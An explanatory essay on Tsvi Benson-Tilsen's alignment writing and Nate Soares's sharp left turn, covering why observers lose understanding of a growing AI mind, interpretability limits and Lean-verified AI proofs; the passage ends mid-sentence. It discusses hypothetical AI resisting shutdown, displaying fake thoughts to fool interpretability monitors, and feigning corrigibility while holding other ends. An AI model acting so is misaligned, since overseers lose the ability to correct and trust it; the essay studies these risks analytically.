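# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty" and the sharp left turn

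## What the essay claims and how it relates to the sharp left turn

"The fraught voyage of aligned novelty" is an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems have the effects their makers intend. Benson-Tilsen argues that a mind that keeps creating new ideas and ways of thinking will outgrow what an observer knew about it, so the observer will struggle to tell what the mind is thinking and what it will do to the world.

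Benson-Tilsen trained in mathematics and logic. According to the staff page of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, he joined in June 2017 to work on the foundations of rational agency. He had already collaborated on "Logical Induction", MIRI's paper on how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. According to the description of a 2025 Doom Debates podcast episode, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, he spent seven years at MIRI, so he was probably still there when he finished the essay on 11 March 2023. On the funding site Manifund, he now lists his field as human intelligence enhancement.

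Benson-Tilsen published the essay on his blog and later crossposted it to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums that host much of the discussion of alignment. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, dates the crosspost to 26 June 2023. Two years later it had 13 points and no comments. The essay is part of a linked series from early 2023. Benson-Tilsen warns readers that the pieces are closer to research notes than to exposition, so context may be missing and terms may shift from one essay to the next. The warning is fair, since he conveys several of the central terms mostly through examples, and some remain imprecise.

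### Soares's sharp left turn

The phrase "sharp left turn" is about nine months older than the essay. Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, used it in *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022) for a point at which an AI's capabilities start to generalize widely while its alignment does not. He guesses that some team will eventually have a system that works well far outside its training conditions, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system would not need to be trained on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares expects that, at the same time, the good behaviour produced by training will turn out to be shallow.

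His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It gave apes hunger and a desire for sex, and those drives served fitness well enough. Apes could not reason about what would help their genes. Humans can, but they kept the old drives instead of adopting genetic fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Someone who had seen how closely the apes' behaviour tracked fitness would have wrongly expected their descendants to pursue it deliberately once they could.

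Soares uses a picture he calls an attractor well to explain why capability should carry over to new conditions when alignment does not. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as sharing out apples and adding up coins both rely on the same arithmetic. A system under enough pressure to perform will move towards those lessons from almost any starting point. But the system could use its good thinking for many different goals, and no comparable force pulls those goals towards what people want. A competent pursuer of nearly any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, so growing competence works against whatever habits of deference the trainers had instilled.

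He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its engineers train an AI in video games to pursue objectives they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from play, and to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*. They also train it to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, so the engineers conclude that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that stopped the AI from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still generalizes well, because avoiding that mistake is part of good reasoning, but the AI's acceptance of shutdown does not generalize.

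Soares does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own design; humans surpassed other animals without being able to do that. He says he is stating a position more than arguing for it. He gives little weight to an AI's good answers to moral questions before the turn, and concedes that people who doubt him now may therefore go on doubting until it is too late. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing an AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a turn. Until then, his position depends heavily on the human case and the image of the well.

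### What connects the two texts

Benson-Tilsen's essay never mentions Soares or the phrase "sharp left turn", and it brings up evolution only as an illustration. Its named references are mostly to Benson-Tilsen's own essays and to terms used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, such as "nearest unblocked strategy". GreaterWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page, which collects posts that forum users have given that tag, had two dozen entries in June 2026, and the essay was not among them. The essay is also not a reply to Soares's critics. The best-known criticism, Quintin Pope's objections to the evolution analogy, appeared a month after Benson-Tilsen had finished.

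So the connection is the reader's inference, based on the two difficulties having the same structure. The tag page defines the sharp left turn as a scenario in which capabilities generalize across many domains while alignment properties that held at earlier stages fail to. Benson-Tilsen describes a mind that gains understanding while previously correct models of its effects stop being correct. Replacing "alignment properties" with "what the observer knew about the mind's effects" makes the two descriptions nearly the same.

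Soares forecasts an event, a period in which a system changes from one kind of thing into another. Benson-Tilsen describes no such threshold. He does expect a mind that develops far beyond its starting point to change fast, but the change continues throughout its development, and an observer's knowledge of the mind keeps going out of date for as long as it keeps learning.

The more important difference is that Soares predicts alignment will fail, while Benson-Tilsen concludes only that an observer will be unable to tell. His conclusion is weaker because a mind that nobody understands might still behave well. Getting from it to Soares's takes a further premise, roughly that good outcomes are a small fraction of the possible ones and a mind nobody can steer will probably not produce one. In Soares's argument, the free parameter supplies this premise. Read as a version of the sharp left turn,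 then, the essay gives a reason why earlier assurances stop holding, but not a sufficient reason to expect disaster.

### Novelty and its kinds

The essay's central concept is "novelty", by which Benson-Tilsen means understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily translate into anything already in it. He uses "understanding" broadly, for anything the mind has available for use. A person can understand how to walk, for example, without being able to explain how. He calls any part of a mind an "element", whether it is a concept, a skill, a belief, a goal or a habit of thought.

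*endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty*, a companion piece from January 2023, sorts novelty by how it fits into the mind that encounters it. Endosystemic novelty fits in the way existing elements do. Examples are a small skill, such as opening a car door, or a new word, which connects to the speaker's other words as they connect to each other. Diasystemic novelty slightly changes how many parts of a mind work at once. Benson-Tilsen's example is the heuristic "investigate boundaries", once a mind applies it automatically across many contexts. Someone with that habit might try formulas at extreme values and ask where a contract's terms stop applying. At the far end he places what he calls cognitive realms, which are whole ways of thinking distinct from the mind's current one.

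Ectosystemic novelty lies outside a mind and is alien to it, connected by a narrow interface at most. Benson-Tilsen places parasystemic novelty between that and full integration. It is tightly connected within one part of a mind but only loosely connected to the rest. A discussion under the piece gives the example of two neighboring communities with mutually unintelligible languages, each a coherent system foreign to the other. Their speakers improvise a pidgin to communicate. In Benson-Tilsen's account, the pidgin consists of small connections that keep forming and breaking, so it is too unstable to be much of a system itself, but it is enough to change the two languages from ectosystemic to parasystemic to each other.

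He presents all of these as overlapping regions with blurry boundaries. A new concept, for example, may be endosystemic or diasystemic depending on how deeply the mind integrates it. The distinction still matters to an observer who keeps track of a mind by listing its parts. The observer can add a new word to the list and carry on, but after a diasystemic change the list may look the same even though the observer's notes on what each item *does* are wrong.

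Which label applies also depends on the mind in question. A way of thinking that an AI has fully absorbed is endosystemic or diasystemic for the AI, but ectosystemic for the people watching unless they learn it themselves.

### Where the voyage starts and where it is going

Benson-Tilsen completed "The voyage of novelty", the earlier companion essay to "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty", on 17 January 2023. A voyage of novelty is a creative search in which a mind progressively takes in new ideas and new ways of thinking. Here the mind is an AI system, which starts without understanding what people want it to understand and finishes when it does understand.

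Such a voyage can safely begin only with what he calls "hand-holdable" structure, which humans can fairly easily keep harmless while a mind explores and uses it. Structure can qualify for several reasons. Some of it hardly matters, such as an AI's knowledge of an obscure grass that no botanist has recorded, unless the grass yields a terrible poison. People fully understand other structure, such as the idea of a coffee cup, so a mind that thinks about cups as humans do won't surprise them there. Engineers might also isolate a piece of structure from the rest of the mind, although Benson-Tilsen distrusts this method because the mind may rebuild the same structure elsewhere. Other structure is narrow. He considers AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, safe because it only plays a narrow kind of game.

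AlphaZero shows that something can be hand-holdable without being understood. No human can say exactly why the program picks one move over another, but it does no harm because it has no information about anything beyond the board, which limits what its moves can do. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with science, in which scientists reshape their own thinking to describe an ever wider range of phenomena, so nobody can set the limits of that range in advance.

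He calls the notion unrefined, and it has a serious problem, which is that safety may be a property only of whole minds. Suppose someone could build a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage. Each idea in the recipe might be harmless alone, but the whole recipe would be a catastrophe because nobody knows how to enforce a ban on a weapon that easy to make. The ability to guess what other people think and want raises a similar problem. It is tolerable in most people, but a far more intelligent mind that was far better at it could manipulate people much more deeply and widely than anyone does now.

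Benson-Tilsen does not regard starting from familiar human concepts as a solution either. He calls whatever produces a body of understanding "dark matter", because people can tell that something generates their ability to walk or to form a concept without knowing what it is. An AI that thought about coffee cups as humans do would need some dark matter of its own. He guesses that most such structure is diasystemic, and he expects it to be more powerful than the understanding it generates and perhaps easy to scale up. An AI might therefore have only safe ideas even though the machinery that produces them is unsafe. This is explicitly an intuition, with no measurements to support it.

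The voyage's destination is structure that people want because they lack it. Benson-Tilsen's examples are designs for nanomachines, which humans could perhaps follow once they had them, and the way of organizing thought that produces such designs quickly. The dilemma is that an AI limited to what humans already understand has little to teach them, but an AI that goes further is valuable because of understanding its overseers lack. In the March essay, he compares the overseers to a layman listening to set theorists. The layman can tell that they are reasoning but cannot check the reasoning or draw the important conclusions from it.

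People can benefit from knowledge they lack, as when they hire a plumber. Benson-Tilsen calls this possession by proxy, and it works because the customer knows roughly what a plumber can and cannot do. Humans could instead learn the new ideas as the AI finds them, which he thinks could make those ideas hand-holdable after all. But this would also limit the AI to the speed at which people learn. The dilemma has exceptions, since a program such as AlphaZero can find things nobody knew and remain harmless if its field is narrow enough. It applies when people want open-ended discovery, which, on his account, is what they want from advanced AI.

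### The source of new structure

tsvibt (2023) defines the *ex quo* (Latin for "out of which") of a mind's creativity as the source of its new structure. The source is proximal if the structure comes from it directly and distal if indirectly. Evolution is the distal source of science because it produced human brains, while human thought and investigation are the proximal source. The development of an individual brain falls somewhere between the two. Someone who set up an evolutionary process that produced humans would not thereby know how humans do science.

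He applies the same division to neural networks. The distal source is training, a search process that engineers set up to adjust the network through a long series of small changes. The features the network has already built up are a more proximal source, because they determine which small change will help next. Engineers wrote the training procedure and know it in full, but they may know very little about how the accumulated changes combine to form the computation that does the job.

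The March essay also brings in evolution here, but for a different purpose than Soares does. Soares uses the human case as evidence about goals, since selection favoured fitness but produced minds that pursue other things. Benson-Tilsen uses it to make a point about knowledge. Someone who fully understood natural selection would not thereby know how a physicist arrives at an idea, and by the same reasoning, engineers who fully understood how they trained an AI might not know how it thinks.

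## Why an observer's understanding of a growing mind stops holding

To learn how a mind thinks, then, an observer has to study the mind itself. In the March essay, Benson-Tilsen describes four obstacles to doing this. He presents them as tendencies and supports them with examples rather than measurements.

### Neurath's ship

The first obstacle is named after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. A growing mind likewise replaces its parts while it runs. Even if an observer correctly works out how the mind's skills lead to its effects on the world, the mind then gains new elements, and some of them change how the old ones work together. The observer's model is then out of date.

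Benson-Tilsen calls an element provisional if it makes sense to treat it as open to revision. He thinks some elements are provisional by nature, because a further stage of growth will always require them to change. The concept of number, which has expanded to include negative, irrational and complex numbers, may be one. To keep understanding such an element, an observer may have to grow in much the same way as the mind does.

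This obstacle is fairly mild on its own. Benson-Tilsen writes only that earlier models "might not stay valid", and an observer who could inspect and understand the mind again after every change would just have a lot of work to do. His remaining arguments are about why a new inspection might fail.

### Alienness and gemini modeling

People often understand each other by holding the same ideas in mind. *Gemini modeling*, a June 2022 essay by Benson-Tilsen, gives the example of Alice, who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she ignores the cupboard, notices green bananas on the counter, and then fetches the cereal. An onlooker can work out that she thought the Cheerios had run out, inferred from the bananas that someone had been shopping, and changed her mind. The onlooker does this by entertaining the same proposition as Alice, "There are Cheerios in the cupboard", and seeing what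 follows from it. People can't predict where a tree will fall in this way, because they can hold Alice's proposition in mind but not a part of the tree.

Gemini modeling means understanding an element of another mind by running one's own twin of it, which requires a similar mental context. Benson-Tilsen compares this to splicing a human gene into a mouse embryo. The embryo supplies much of what the gene needs to act as a gene, whereas a machine that only copies DNA does not. Similarly, a belief needs a mind that draws conclusions from it. When a commenter summarized the idea as matching the relevant connections between elements, Benson-Tilsen mostly agreed but added that the twin should also develop into the same thing as the original if each mind investigated it further.

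Because an element depends on its context, a change in one element can make the observer's model of another inaccurate, even if that other element has not changed. Benson-Tilsen's example is code that calls a function which someone then alters. To illustrate with invented numbers, let total(x) = x + fee(x), where x is a price and fee(x) = 2, so that total(100) = 102. A programmer then changes the fee to a tenth of the price, fee(x) = 0.1x. Now total(100) = 110, but an observer who rereads the code of total will find it unchanged. Spot checks can also miss the change, since total(20) is 22 under both rules.

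A part's effects also depend on how the rest of the system uses it. If a program that used total to print quotations starts using it to charge customers' cards, the same function has new consequences. Similarly, an agent might keep its goal but change its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose actions given what it believes and wants, and then pursue the goal quite differently.

Benson-Tilsen argues that alien ideas make the rest of a mind harder to understand. An idea that no human has is hard to understand in itself, and it also becomes part of the context for the mind's more familiar ideas, which makes those harder to understand too. Speed adds to the problem, because the elements of a fast-changing mind would be suited to its pace, and no human mind could provide a context that changes that quickly.

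His 2022 essay also gives a reason for optimism. Propositions tend to mean the same thing in different minds because the pursuit of truth constrains how any mind can use them. If much of an AI's new structure converges in this way, humans could still gemini model parts of it, at least after learning the background. He does not estimate how much would converge, and he thinks gemini modeling could be impossible for a mind in a different cognitive realm.

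### Inexplicitness and conceptual Doppelgängers

Asking the mind to explain itself would give the observer only a partial account, because much of a mind's structure is not available even to the mind. In an earlier essay, tsvibt (2023) calls an element explicit when it is available to relate to other elements wherever that would be suitable. As an example of an assumption that was not explicit, he cites Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, who made an infinite sequence of arbitrary choices in a proof without recognizing that no rule could specify them. Ernst Zermelo later stated the hidden assumption as the axiom of choice. Cantor could have listed his assumptions honestly and still left this one out.

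Benson-Tilsen expects new structure to start out inexplicit. He thinks this applies especially to whatever generates a mind's ideas and to diasystemic changes, which also tend to have the broadest consequences.

Conceptual Doppelgängers, one form of inexplicitness, are separate elements that deal with the same thing. The morning star and the evening star were Doppelgängers for anyone who did not know that both are Venus. In *the conceptual doppelgaenger problem*, from October 2022, Benson-Tilsen also describes someone who can picture how to undo a rotation or a stretch and has written a program that inverts matrices, but fails to notice when the program gives an answer that would look obviously wrong if pictured. Both understandings are about inverting linear transformations, but the person barely connects them.

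An observer who finds an AI's concept of a coffee cup and sees that it is inactive cannot conclude that the AI is not thinking about the cup. The AI might be calculating how to move an object of that shape and density without using the concept. Searching for structure that shares a lot of information with the known concept could expose a crude deception, in which a mind displays fake thoughts while thinking its real ones with an exact copy. The search would work less well on a Doppelgänger, or substitute for the concept, that was partial, spread across other skills, or rebuilt from simpler parts whenever the mind needed it. Penalizing a mind for thinking about something could even create Doppelgängers, because the mind would still benefit from understanding it and would tend to find another way to do so.

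Doppelgängers also make it harder to see what a mind could become. Before mathematicians had a general theory of groups, Évariste Galois studied permutations of the roots of polynomials, and Felix Klein studied the transformations that preserve geometric structures. The two subjects share a structure. For example, the six ways to permute three roots combine exactly as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle do. Once mathematicians made this structure explicit, they could apply the same theorem about groups to both subjects. Someone who had understood each subject only separately could not easily have inferred the theory that came from uniting them.

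### Noncomprehensiveness

The last obstacle concerns how much an observer's partial knowledge of the mind is worth. Comprehending an element, in Benson-Tilsen's sense, means knowing it well enough that some conclusions about it will hold across a very wide range of future contexts. Most everyday knowledge of other minds doesn't meet this standard. For example, a customer's rough idea of what a plumber can do covers only the present. If the plumber studies acoustics, their existing knowledge of how pipes carry vibrations may have a new use.

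Benson-Tilsen connects this to what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. It may be easy to verify that a system's output has a desired property X, but much harder to verify that the system optimized for X alone and that the output contains nothing subtly bad.

The gap between a mind and an observer's understanding of it grows when poorly understood parts build new ones. If nobody understands the builder, nobody has grounds for assuming that what it builds will stay within known limits, and the same is true of whatever the new part goes on to build. Benson-Tilsen denies that this is double counting. When a part builds something strange, the observer learns that the builder was stranger than they had realized, and the mind also gains another strange element.

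This argument holds only if nothing independent of the builder restricts what it can build, which isn't always the case. A bank vault limits what a burglar can take even if nobody knows how the burglar thinks, and the essay gives its own examples of things an observer can know without knowing the details.

### What an observer can still know

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, constantly revises his view of a position as he thinks about it. A weaker player can predict that he will win, but not which moves he will make.

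An observer can make another kind of prediction about a mind that reasons with probabilities. Whatever the mind comes to believe about a proposition P, its beliefs should satisfy p(P) ≈ 1 − p(not P). If it assigns P a probability of 0.7, it should assign "not P" about 0.3. The observer may not know whether the mind will assign P 0.7 or 0.2, and so may not know what it will do, but can rule out behavior that would require confidence in both P and "not P".

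Benson-Tilsen also grants that if a search has a unique, verifiable answer and is perfectly implemented, how it found the answer doesn't matter once someone has verified the result. Finally, an observer who knew that an agent fundamentally wanted X and nothing else would partly understand the whole agent. The observer might still be unable to predict its actions, but would know that it would use every new ability to pursue X.

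These exceptions are narrower than they look. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. The rule about probabilities holds only while many parts of the mind keep supporting it. Benson-Tilsen calls such regularities "polygenic", like traits that depend on many genes. He simply assumes that someone knows what the agent wants. AI developers have come closest to building a system that fits the exception for verifiable answers.

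### Proofs that nobody had understood

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a large set of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than standard methods do. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But the day after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards the conjecture, told him that its proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics".

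Lean can settle such a proof because a small trusted kernel checks the proof terms, so nobody needs to trust the terms themselves, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*. It makes no difference whether whoever found the proof was brilliant, lucky or malicious. With Lean, the layman listening to set theorists can now check their reasoning without understanding it, but is no closer to seeing what else follows from it.

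The assurance covers the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for n ≥ 3) but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once, but a statement that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions is much harder to check. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

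The answer is also not as unique as the exception requires. A mathematical statement is either true or false, but a true one can have many proofs. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The problem concerns how large a circuit of additions and multiplications must be to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), while OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

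In December an OpenAI model gave two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that Lean has checked the proof that uses objects called monopoles but not the one that uses "lasagna modules". According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal theorem also leaves out the papers' broader result that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. People can therefore rely on the conjecture being false without having the same assurance about everything else the model wrote.

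Xena gives a practical example of how easily X can come without "only X". Its author put the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before compiling them, because AI-written code could in theory delete the files on the machine. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not what else happens when someone runs the code.

We can learn even less from the proofs about the system that found them. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Reading the proofs would not make up for the missing records, partly because a proof can be so long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean code for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's models,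 at 17.4 million lines. If a model has found a powerful general way of thinking, this may show first in its theorems, but checking them will not reveal where else the model might use it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims verified in Lean, so in Benson-Tilsen's terms he possesses those theorems by proxy. Friedman calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it.

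The exception now covers many more questions than it did in 2023, but only those that people can state exactly and a machine can check. Nobody has formally stated "this plan will leave people better off" so that Lean's kernel could check a proof of it.

### How far interpretability gets

Where no checker exists, observers have to look inside the system. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. According to the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers almost never understand the mechanisms a system learns.

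One leading tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a small number of active "features", which researchers then try to label. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can also push the model's activity in the direction of a feature and watch what changes. This can reveal that a model is using a concept that never appears in its output.

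Doppelgängers remain a problem for it. *A is for absorption*, a paper cited in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), examines cases in which a feature seems to stand for a general property but fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. An observer who watched only the general feature would miss those cases. The difficulty also appears in the titles of two papers cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026): *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* and one beginning *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, which is about how results vary with the random starting point of training. If a different run can divide the same network into different features, finding one feature for a topic is weak evidence that an observer has found everything that deals with it.

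Alienness is harder to test, because researchers can most easily label concepts they already understand. *Sparse Transformer* uses a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Its neurons respond to things like syntax and characters' states, and a model of that size can't represent abstract reasoning. Testing a method on such a model can show whether it recovers familiar concepts, but not whether it would work on unfamiliar ones.

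On 7 May 2026 Anthropic announced a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh points out that Anthropic itself describes the translating component as "fundamentally a black box". Benson-Tilsen counts translation as a kind of gemini modeling, which works when the reader already has the concept. A reader can also learn new concepts from text, as people do from textbooks, but that takes time, and the reader would need a way to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

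Researchers disagree about how much to expect from mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behavior despite years of effort, and mentions that Google DeepMind researchers deprioritized sparse autoencoders that March. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

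Benson-Tilsen's criticism is not limited to the record of any one tool. In a dialogue he published in 2024, explorers find an alien computer and try to understand its program by watching its memory. He supposes that the program uses a hash table, which stores each item at a location computed from the item itself, and that the observer has never heard of one. The same data can leave different patterns in memory on different runs. An expert might recognize the hash table, but this observer would not know what to look for, even with complete access to the memory and processor. Training a program to predict the next memory state might not help either, because the observer could still be unable to rebuild the hash table or use the idea elsewhere.

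He advises the observer to program computers for some demanding purpose, because that is how people come to invent such structures. For minds, the equivalent is to investigate one's own thinking. The analogy leaves out an important difference, since the explorers cannot question the alien computer, but researchers can question a language model and use other models to help interpret it. However, a model's answers can include only what is explicit enough for it to express, so they may leave out the structure that matters.

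In a forum discussion, Benson-Tilsen criticized empirical interpretability for focusing on what is easy to study, namely things people can already recognize. One participant replied that the Doppelgänger problem was a fairly standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, and that research on how networks change during training could address diasystemic novelty. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this research might make progress but objected that researchers were putting off the hard problems. He also said that language models are not minds, so studying them would reveal little. That claim is harder to defend now that models produce new mathematical constructions, though many separate proofs do not show a mind that keeps building on its own discoveries.

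When pressed, he described an experiment that would come closer to the problem. A system that doesn't explicitly understand Bayesian reasoning, which means updating probabilities on evidence, would practice playing gambling games and predicting simple physical systems. The researchers, perhaps with access to only part of its internals, would have to notice Bayesian reasoning emerging in many places before the system made it explicit. He thinks even this would be an easy version of the problem, because the researchers would already know what Bayesian reasoning is.

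## Why the mind keeps changing, becomes an agent and has no known fixed values

Benson-Tilsen argues that a mind probably won't stop growing once it becomes useful, that it will probably tend to act on the world, and that nobody knows how to determine what it would aim at. If it did stop growing, observers who barely understood it could cope, because they would have time to study it. They could also worry less if it had no tendency to act on the world.

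### Learning that does not switch off

In *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity*, Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT, 2023) argues that a mind that has grown far more capable than those around it will probably keep growing. A mind that understands far more than every mind around it can't have copied most of that understanding from them. Something about it must generate new understanding, which he calls being on a trajectory of creativity, and whatever does so will probably generate more. One commenter couldn't follow the claim well enough to judge it. Benson-Tilsen replied that there is probably some compact reason when a mind comes to understand a great deal, and that copying can't be the reason for the most capable mind around.

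Benson-Tilsen grants that engineers could stop any AI system of the time from improving while it kept running. They only had to stop adjusting the network, which then behaved as a fixed function, perhaps with some randomness. He suspects that this wouldn't work on a strong mind, and he calls his reasons "gestures".

The most important of them is that nobody understands creativity well enough to write its source into a program, so anyone who makes a strong mind will have made something that found its own way of learning. The mind could still learn that way if the training procedure were switched off, just as human science would continue if genetic evolution stopped.

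He also thinks that using an idea and extending it are often the same work. A chess player knows the general rule that pieces should come into play quickly, but the best move in a particular position may block the player's own bishop to prevent something the opponent is planning. To find that move, the player has to work out what the rule means in that position and weigh it against everything else on the board. Benson-Tilsen regards this kind of work as a large part of creativity. Its results can accumulate, as they did in the history of writing. To write a word for speaking, a scribe could combine the sign for "mouth" with the sign for a word that began with the right sound. Each combination solved a small practical problem, and over time the solutions added up to new scripts, so Benson-Tilsen sees no clear line between using the old signs and inventing new ones.

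A mind could in principle do all this work and then forget it, but Benson-Tilsen considers that a "delicate, probably unnatural" arrangement. A commenter objected that neural networks seem to do a lot of reasoning and then throw it away. If so, the arrangement can't be all that delicate or unnatural. Benson-Tilsen replied that certain language tasks require people to do something crucial to their intelligence, which a language model skips even when it performs the task well. He didn't say what this is, so his reply is hard to test. The reply also means that his argument implies little about the systems that existed when he wrote.

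Someone else replied that long-term memory was a natural improvement to language models, and that systems without it would probably struggle to perform as well. The commenter who had objected answered that memory is also risky because it lets strange behavior build up, and that Microsoft had already shortened its Bing chatbot's conversations to limit this. Benson-Tilsen was worried about a network in which training had produced an internal ability to learn how to learn, because pausing the training would not pause that ability. He said he would be surprised to see such an ability arise in the architectures he knew of.

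Developers have since added the memory. In *Building a C Compiler With a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini describes assigning a team of AI agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and then leaving them mostly unsupervised. Agents of this kind keep code, notes and test results in files, so a later session can build on what an earlier one worked out. This somewhat weakens the objection, because the agents no longer discard all their reasoning.

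But the network usually stays fixed while the agent works, and the agent accumulates mostly text that people can read, copy or delete. Engineers can stop this sort of improvement by deleting the files, but they have a good reason not to, because the agent would then have to rediscover what it had learned. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, a note about which test failed is endosystemic, while a note such as "always check the extreme cases first" is closer to diasystemic. Deeper changes to how the agent thinks mostly have to wait until developers train its successor. So deployed agents accumulate what they learn, as he expected of strong minds, but their learning remains easier to separate from their operation than he expected.

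### From new ideas to agency

In the March essay, tsvibt uses "agent" loosely to mean a mind that pushes the world in some direction by choosing actions it predicts will lead to outcomes that score highly on a fixed criterion. He claims that a mind on a far-ranging voyage of novelty will probably have large effects on the world, and that its agency will arrive "unannounced".

Benson-Tilsen's discussion of investigation comes closest to an argument that the mind becomes an agent. To find much that is new, a mind has to investigate on its own in unfamiliar territory, where its makers can't tell it in advance what to look at. Choosing what to examine next and giving up on failed approaches resemble what agents do. Even here he writes only that autonomous investigation "maybe" can't be separated from agency.

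He adds that some discoveries may require an agent, or at least come most easily to one. His example is the idea of truth in general as something to investigate. An agent free to explore any field will come across ideas that help with almost any goal, and people would want many of the same ideas for their own purposes. He asks what other kind of system could find them but doesn't answer. This shows only that agents are one way to get such ideas, and his argument needs a stronger claim.

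The remaining reasons are suggestions or bare assertions. Benson-Tilsen says that a mind that gains a lot of structure becomes strategically coherent, but gives no mechanism. He also says that the sources of a mind's new ideas have some agency in them, and that the process of handing those ideas to people is not separate from those sources. He suggests that looking for new ideas means looking for new possibilities, and that there may be no boundary between making something possible and making it actual. That seems hasty, because a chemist can work out a route to a poison without making any, although checking that the route works would require making some.

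He also thinks that a little strategic thinking could turn a mind with hardly any agency into one that optimizes the world. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, describes a similar problem with using AI to do alignment research. The AI has to be intelligent enough for the work, yet so absorbed in it that it never thinks about its own goals. If it starts thinking about the big picture, Larsen expects things to go badly. But he assumes the AI already has goals that differ from people's, so his scenario isn't evidence that learning produces such goals. Neither writer estimates how much reflection this would take.

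Some researchers doubt that advanced AI has to be agentic. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* supports this doubt by citing Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, in which many systems each perform particular tasks, though it allows that there may be pressures towards agency. A recent result in mathematics also gives the doubt some support, because it shows that at least some important novelty doesn't require an agent that acts freely in the world. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one shot, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts. The model did investigate in a sense, since it had to choose between approaches as it reasoned, but people gave it the question and it stopped when it had an answer.

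For longer jobs, developers choose agents anyway. Carlini's team of agents was useful for writing a compiler because nobody had to direct each step. People built this agency openly and deliberately because they wanted the work done. Benson-Tilsen's practical conclusion that very capable systems will act on the world may therefore hold even if his claim that novelty brings agency does not.

### Why values give no fixed reference point

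Agency could even help an observer who knew what the agent ultimately wanted. But the agent would need to have an ultimate aim that stays the same and that the observer can discover. In the last part of the March essay, Benson-Tilsen doubts that people can count on any of these conditions.

A mind's values may not be cleanly separable from its understanding, especially before it has settled on pursuing one kind of world. For example, what an AI built to protect humans actually protects depends on what it regards as human. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's later posts imagined such an AI learning that most of what people mean by "human" also applies to some artificial minds. The AI would then pursue something different, even though nobody had edited its goal. If values consist partly of concepts, whatever makes a growing mind's concepts hard to follow also makes its values hard to follow.

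Subgoals can also make it hard to tell what ultimate ends an AI has. An AI that wants to cure diseases and an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible both have a use for computing power and a reason to avoid being switched off, so they might behave alike for a long time. Benson-Tilsen suggests that an observer might not even be able to tell whether a mind has ultimate ends of its own. A mind that accepts corrections might be corrigible, meaning that it serves people and lets them correct it, or it might have its own ends and accept corrections for now because doing so is useful.

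Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. If A and B are two hypotheses about an AI's aims and b is its observed behavior, then

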